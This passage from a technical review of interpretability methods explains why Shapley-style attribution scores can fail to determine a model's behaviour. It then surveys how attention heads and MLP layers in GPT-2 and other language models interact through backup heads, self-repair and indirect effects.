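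In another of their examples, two features are always equal, so all real inputs lie on a diagonal of the input space. SHAP also evaluates the model off the diagonal, where the model's outputs can be changed without affecting any prediction on real data. Among grid functions whose average on the data is zero, any behaviour on the diagonal is compatible with the same scores. Kumar and colleagues objected to SHAP's reliance on impossible inputs, and here that reliance leaves the scores with no information about the model's behaviour on real data.

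The title is stronger than what the paper proves. Whether scores are informative depends on the class of functions the user considers possible, not on how simple the particular function is, so the same scores can be informative for one user and not for another. Some explanations, such as the nearest input that receives a different label, are informative even for trees of any depth, because every input closer to x must have the same label as x. However, practical methods rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest such input, and one that is only nearby is uninformative for these trees.

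Günther and colleagues also show that a supplier can make some explanations informative by adding a guarantee. Among functions with bounded gradients, the gradient at x alone does not narrow down which one the model computes, but it does if the supplier also certifies that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of x. They doubt that current methods can satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

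Their definition does not measure how informative an explanation is, as they acknowledge. An explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity at all, even by an amount no user would notice. The negative results are therefore stronger than the positive ones. They hold for perfectly computed scores and for any method of extracting information from those scores, while a positive result does not mean a person could learn anything useful.

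### Rankings that change with retraining

Some users only want to know which feature matters most. Caraker and colleagues argue that when features are strongly correlated, even a ranking of them cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, and "complete" here means only that the ranking covers every pair of features. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers and has not been peer-reviewed.

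If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run may produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking puts a different feature on top for each model, so it isn't stable across training runs. Caraker and colleagues report such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging scores over at least 25 models and reporting interchangeable features as tied.

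The proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This guards against errors of logic, but it can't establish that real models satisfy the assumptions. The core theorem assumes only that retraining can reverse the order of the features, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The more detailed results, such as how lopsided the scores become for a given correlation, depend on further assumptions about how particular models learn.

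Attributions can also be unstable outside tables of correlated features. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks all performed well and differed only in their random seeds, with the same data and task. The average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. It was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter.

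The maps may still be correct despite these figures, because networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, whose correct scores should differ. But the figures are a reason not to use one network's map to learn about the heart, since the map of another equally good network would lead to a different conclusion. A researcher who wants to know how one particular network works doesn't need her results to hold for a retrained copy.

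### What carries over to components

The argument of Bilodeau and colleagues fails at its first step when components are either clean or at baseline. A single component's score is v(A) − v(none), which is exactly the effect of ablating it, because there are no other values at which the function could change. If there are several components and none interact, each score again equals the component's ablation effect, whichever of the others are ablated. Additive scores therefore work perfectly for components in the same models where they fail for continuous features.

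When components interact, their Shapley values no longer determine the effect of ablating one of them. An AND gate and an OR gate both give each of their two components, A and B, a Shapley value of 1/2, but ablating A alone removes the output of the AND gate and has no effect on the OR gate. Suppose we test the hypothesis H₀ that ablating A alone has no effect against the hypothesis H₁ that it removes the output. A test based only on the Shapley values cannot distinguish the two gates, so its specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

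In general, the Shapley value of one of two components is the average of its first-in and last-in effects. If k is the interaction, then

last-in effect of A = score(A) + k/2

first-in effect of A = score(A) − k/2.

The scores don't determine the interaction k. In the first worked example, the Shapley values were 3.5 and 2.5, the interaction was 3, and ablating A lowered v by 5. A network with v(A) = 5, v(B) = 4 and v(A,B) = 6 has the same Shapley values, but its interaction is −3 and ablating A lowers v by only 2.

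For any number of components, two networks can have the same Shapley values but behave differently. The dual of a value function assigns each set of components the value lost when that set is removed from the clean run, and it always has the same Shapley values as the original function. If a second network's outputs followed the dual of the first, each component's effect when added first in one network would equal its effect when added last in the other. For example, each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would score 1/144 whether together they formed an AND gate or an OR gate, but removing any one head would destroy the output of the AND gate and leave the output of the OR gate intact.

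With three or more components, we can also copy the step in which Bilodeau and colleagues change a function far from x. The clean run takes the place of x, and runs with many components off are far away. Suppose the output is 6 with A, B and C all on, 4 with any one of them off, and 2 with only B or only C on. We vary only the output when A is on and the other two are off.

| v(A) | Effect of ablating A, B or C alone | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B, and of C |
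|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 each | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 each | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 each | 3 | 1.5 |

The three networks respond identically to every single ablation. Their scores differ because their outputs differ when two components are off at once. We could give A any score by choosing v(A), its output alone. Without interactions, we couldn't choose v(A) freely, because it would have to match A's contribution in the other runs. The middle row of the table shows the case without interactions.

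Choosing a different complete split does not remove the difficulty. With at least two components, the total effect and the n single-ablation effects are n + 1 quantities that can vary independently. A complete, linear split has only n scores, and these already determine the total, so they cannot also determine all n single-ablation effects. For instance, adding A first and B second gives scores of 0 and 1 for the AND gate and 1 and 0 for the OR gate, which separates the two. However, the AND gate then has the same scores as a network in which B produces the output alone and A does nothing.

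On/off components correspond most closely to the known grid of Günther and colleagues, with two cells per feature, where SHAP scores are informative. That result is compatible with AND and OR gates having the same Shapley values. Once we know that the clean run outputs 1, v(none), v(A) and v(B) are still unknown for either gate. Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 imply that v(none) is 0 and that v(A) equals v(B). This rules out most functions, but v(A) could still be 0 (an AND gate), 1 (an OR gate) or any other number.

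With more components, the scores determine much less of the model's behaviour. Günther and colleagues point out that d scores supply d equations for 2^d − 1 unknown values, so ten components give ten equations for 1,023 unknowns. Their proof for the grid also requires at least as many random inputs as there are unknowns, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ for the heads of GPT-2 small. It assumes a baseline distribution that covers the whole grid rather than a single baseline run.

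Further knowledge about the network can narrow the possibilities, as it can for features. Suppose switching a component on never lowers the output. If two components have Shapley values of 0.9 and 0.1, then v(A) cannot exceed the total of 1 and v(B) cannot fall below 0, so the interaction must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Ablating A lowers the output by between 0.8 and 1, and ablating B lowers it by at most 0.2. If the scores are instead 1/2 and 1/2, ablating either component could lower the output by anything from 0 to 1, so equal scores are less informative than uneven ones.

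The assumption that contributions are never negative is less useful for larger networks. A component comes last in 1/n of the orderings, so its last-in effect can be up to n times its Shapley value. With 144 heads and a total effect of 1, a head with a score of 0.01 could have a last-in effect equal to the total. A score of exactly zero would still show that a component contributes nothing in any ordering, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they all are. Without the assumption, a zero score may just mean that positive and negative contributions cancel.

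The original theorem applies directly when a researcher makes small changes to an activation instead of replacing it, because activations vary continuously. As in the one-feature example, a score based on the clean and baseline values does not determine whether increasing the clean activation by 10% would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

For both the gates and GPT-2 small, a researcher can run the experiment she cares about. One extra run, with A ablated and B clean, distinguishes the AND gate from the OR gate. In GPT-2 small, the 288 runs that measure every head's first-in and last-in effects also show how much each head's contribution changes between the clean and baseline settings.

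## How strongly components of language models interact

Researchers studying the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name found early on that a component's first-in and last-in effects can be far apart. If the two effects were nearly equal, the choice between splits that average marginal contributions would hardly matter, because they would all give nearly the same scores.

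### Backup heads and self-repair

In this name task, called indirect object identification, the right name is the one that has appeared only once in the sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit for the task in GPT-2 small, in which three name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Knocking out all three lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour and made up for the loss. The paper labels eight of these heads backup name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

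Some of the compensation comes from two "negative" heads, which suppress tokens that the model is already predicting, including the correct name. Without the name movers, the model predicts that name less strongly, so these heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation on this task to these two heads.

Such compensation is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in *The Hydra Effect* and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also described layers as fairly loosely coupled, because an ablation affected only a few later layers.

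In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct effect, the amount its output directly adds to the correct token's logit, with how much the logit fell after ablation. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one simple mechanism could explain it.

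They traced perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final normalisation step. Removing a head often shortens the vector in the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, of which the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling is 2%. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the rescaling raises to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

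### The natural and the pure indirect effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues connected these findings to causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change from the baseline prompt to the clean one, and the intermediate variable is a component M. The bypass R is everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through M, including the output of the other heads in M's layer. Later components belong to neither M nor R, and they recompute their outputs from the residual stream they receive.

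M and R can each be clean or at baseline, which gives four outputs. Denoising restores M in the baseline run and measures the pure indirect effect:

pure = v(M) − v(none).

Noising removes M from the clean run and measures the natural indirect effect:

natural = v(M,R) − v(R).

Subtracting the first from the second gives

natural − pure = v(M,R) − v(M) − v(R) + v(none),

which is the interaction between M and its bypass. Noising therefore measures the pure effect plus the interaction. If we also define the pure direct effect as v(R) − v(none), the total effect v(M,R) − v(none) is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect and the interaction.

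The names can be confusing because Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it as what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure effect. They follow a later convention because most researchers use noising.

### When the interaction vanishes

The size of the interaction depends on how the rest of the network responds to the residual stream. Let Ψ(z) be the output when the stream is z, and let δ_M and δ_R be the changes that M and R make to the stream. With z starting at its baseline value,

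interaction = Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_R) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_R) + Ψ(z).

If z were a single number and Ψ(z) = z², this would equal 2δ_Mδ_R. The 2 is the second derivative of z², so the interaction is the product of the two changes and the curvature. For a real network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the same relation with vectors:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_R,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four streams. The proof integrates twice. The natural and pure effects are both integrals of the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M, and the difference between those slopes is an integral of the second derivative in the direction δ_R. It follows that

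|interaction| ≤ |δ_M| · |δ_R| · (the greatest curvature on the parallelogram).

The interaction is zero if either M or R does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if the effects of changing M and R add, as they do when Ψ is linear plus a constant. Ψ can still be nonlinear when the interaction is zero, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average.

The bound shows what makes interactions large, but it is too loose to give a useful number for a given model. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) used the weights of small transformers to calculate an upper limit on curvature for an attention head followed by the MLP layer in its own block. The limit was 650 to 2,400 times the greatest curvature he found by sampling.

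Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran two experiments whose results fit their theory. In the first, they moved the activations of six heads gradually from clean to baseline, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. In the second, they tested 129 small programs that the Tracr compiler had turned into transformers. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. Researchers use these programs to test methods for finding circuits, but a method that works on them may fail on trained models, where components share the stream.

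### How much the rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model by their natural effects and by their pure effects. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Right name, with the two names swapped in the baseline prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
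| Greater-Than (complete a date with a later year) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Right name, with unrelated names in the baseline prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Right name, with unrelated names in the baseline prompt | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The prompts for subject–verb agreement differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so δ_M and δ_R are small, the two measures agree, and an additive score is safe to use. The two versions of the name task use the same model, but the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509 when unrelated names replace the original ones.

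The lowest correlations, 0.15 and 0.10, don't prove that interactions are stronger in larger models. Rank correlation counts every head equally, and larger models have more heads that hardly affect the task and whose order matters little. But pure and natural effects also rank the most important heads differently. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the ten heads with the largest pure effects and the ten with the largest natural effects have only four in common.

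A researcher could keep interactions small by choosing similar prompts, but this would also change what she measures. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching hardly tests the heads that detect repetition. None of the four induction heads, which help detect it, then ranks in the top 26 by natural effect, whereas one of them ranks second when the names are unrelated.

### Heads that matter in only one setting

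The next table shows six heads on the name task with unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9. The values are in logits, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
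| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction head | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative head | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 restores 2.575 logits when the rest of the model is at baseline, but removing it from the clean run lowers the result by only 0.294. If we treat the head and its bypass as two players, the head's share can be anywhere between these values, and the Shapley value puts it at 1.43. The effect of L9H6 changes sign, since the head helps when everything else is at baseline but slightly hurts the clean run.

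L8H6 and L5H5 have the opposite pattern. Neither contributes on its own, because a signal about the repeated name is useful only if other heads act on it. Using only denoising would lead someone to conclude that these heads hardly matter, while using only noising would lead them to underrate the most effective name mover. Which mechanism ranks as most important therefore depends on the rule for dividing the interaction.

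The averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect, so a head's average is a poor guide to what it does on a particular sentence.

### Interactions between components

The figures so far compare one component with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between particular components:

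cross-component interaction = loss from ablating both − loss from ablating A − loss from ablating B.

This term measures a change in the opposite direction from the earlier one, so the signs are easy to confuse. The single-component interaction is how much a component's effect grows when its surroundings change from baseline to clean. The cross-component interaction is how much a component's effect grows when another component changes from clean to baseline. For components that help with the task, the signs have the following meanings.

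| Relationship | Single-component interaction | Cross-component interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The parts need each other (AND) | Positive | Negative |
| The parts back each other up (OR) | Negative | Positive |

This is the sign change that appeared when we measured dividends from the clean run instead of the baseline.

MLP 1 and MLP 2 of GPT-2 small are an example of backup. On the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 0.216, about a fifth of the joint loss. Assigning all of this excess to MLP 1 raises its share to 0.590 and ranks it above MLP 2, while splitting the excess equally keeps MLP 2 ahead. Even a moderate interaction can therefore reverse a ranking, depending on how it is divided. Earlier researchers had described the first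 few MLP layers as a chain in which nearly every layer relies on those before it, but had not tested them in combination.

The largest interaction is between the 26 heads of the name circuit and the other 118. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 outside heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by about 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so the cross-component interaction is −2.52. If we again treat the two groups as players, sharing the interaction equally gives the outside heads a score of 0.18. Removing these heads changes the logit difference by more than 1 in either case, so readers could easily misread the small score as meaning that they hardly matter.

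Some cross-component interactions don't require curvature. Suppose that in a linear network, A writes a signal worth 2 and B copies it to the output. Ablating A, B or both lowers the output by 2 each time, so the cross-component interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, while the single-component interactions of A and B are zero. The −2 appears because B recomputes after A is ablated, so both ablations remove the same signal. If B were held at its clean activation instead, ablating A alone would not change the output, and the interaction would disappear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute cross-component interactions to nonlinearities that the components share, but heads in series would produce them in a linear network too. This may partly explain why all 36 pairs of a head like L8H6 and a head that supplies it with information about the repeated name have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503.

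Single-component interactions cannot replace tests of combinations, because they show that a head depends on the rest of the model but not which part it depends on. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers and have the negative single-component interactions expected of backups, but ablating the name movers changes the effect of three of them by at most 0.02. The same ablation raises the effect of L10H2, whose single-component interaction is only −0.07, from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head, L11H2, goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

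### Findings in favour of additive scores

Several results suggest that components' effects are often close to additive. In the circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates. This gives limited support for additivity, because they label a connection as part of an ADDER gate if separate noising and denoising searches both keep it. Both searches could keep a component with a first-in effect of 2 and a last-in effect of 5, even though these differ by 3 because of a large interaction. The proportions of the gates also depended on the search method, with one finding about equal numbers of all three kinds of connection and another finding far more ADDER connections.

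Component modelling offers stronger support, since its linear scores predicted the effects of new random ablations of GPT-2 well. Bair and colleagues also see no need to model interactions when the aim is only to find a few heads that matter for a task.

These successes are compatible with the large interactions in the name circuit. Random ablations rarely remove a head and its backups together, whereas researchers studying a mechanism deliberately remove components that work together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives evidence that the backups' importance depends specifically on the loss of the name movers. When the name movers were removed, the method ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time. When other sets of three heads were removed, matched for depth and the damage they caused, it did so about 40% of the time, below chance. Additive scores are therefore most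 trustworthy for random ablations and similar prompts, and least trustworthy for groups of components chosen because they do related work.

### Larger models

Most of the detailed figures come from one circuit in GPT-2 small and from prompts built on a few templates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared rankings in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but their analysis of individual heads covers only GPT-2 small. They warn that interactions may be harder to interpret in models whose components do not form such distinct groups.

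In the closest test on a newer model, Khemais searched for circuits for the name task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using only five pairs of names. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. In each of these, he ablated one head and one MLP layer, separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of that sum. Interactions of this size would change some rankings but not others. However, three examples are too few to estimate a typical size.

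Components also interact in other tasks. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model predict repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token that followed it. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this benefit, depending on the model. The figures were lowest for GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, where other components apparently compensated. In the four models where ablating the five heads alone mattered, the interaction was in the opposite direction. The loss from ablating these heads plus the loss from ablating the rest of their group was well over the loss from ablating the whole group.

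In Llama 3.1 8B, Butler and colleagues found that interactions between heads in the same layer became more significant in deeper layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that in all eight models tested outside the GPT-2 family, adding the backups its method found made a circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads. This suggests that backups are not unique to GPT-2, though it doesn't show what share of the total effect they account for.

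Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler account of self-repair than Rushing and Nanda do. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues treated the signal from these core neurons as a dose λ, with 1 for the clean activation, 0 for the midpoint between a true and a false version of the statement, and −1 for the activation from the opposite version. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer at several doses. Between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed straight lines:

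contribution = own part + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. A counterweight opposes the core's signal in the intact model, and weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. This response is proportional, but an experimenter who compares only the clean run with an ablated one may mistake it for a backup switching on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance.

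On/off scores are not additive even when the line is straight, because its slope means that a unit's contribution depends on the state of the core. A single score measures that contribution at only one dose. Zero and mean ablation set the dose without controlling it, so it differs from prompt to prompt. A purely linear network would also produce such lines, because a later unit could pass on a fixed fraction of the core's signal with its sign reversed.

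Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and selected units whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other units. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggested for single heads on ordinary text. The two studies examined different components on different data, so neither figure measures how much normalisation contributes to self-repair in general.
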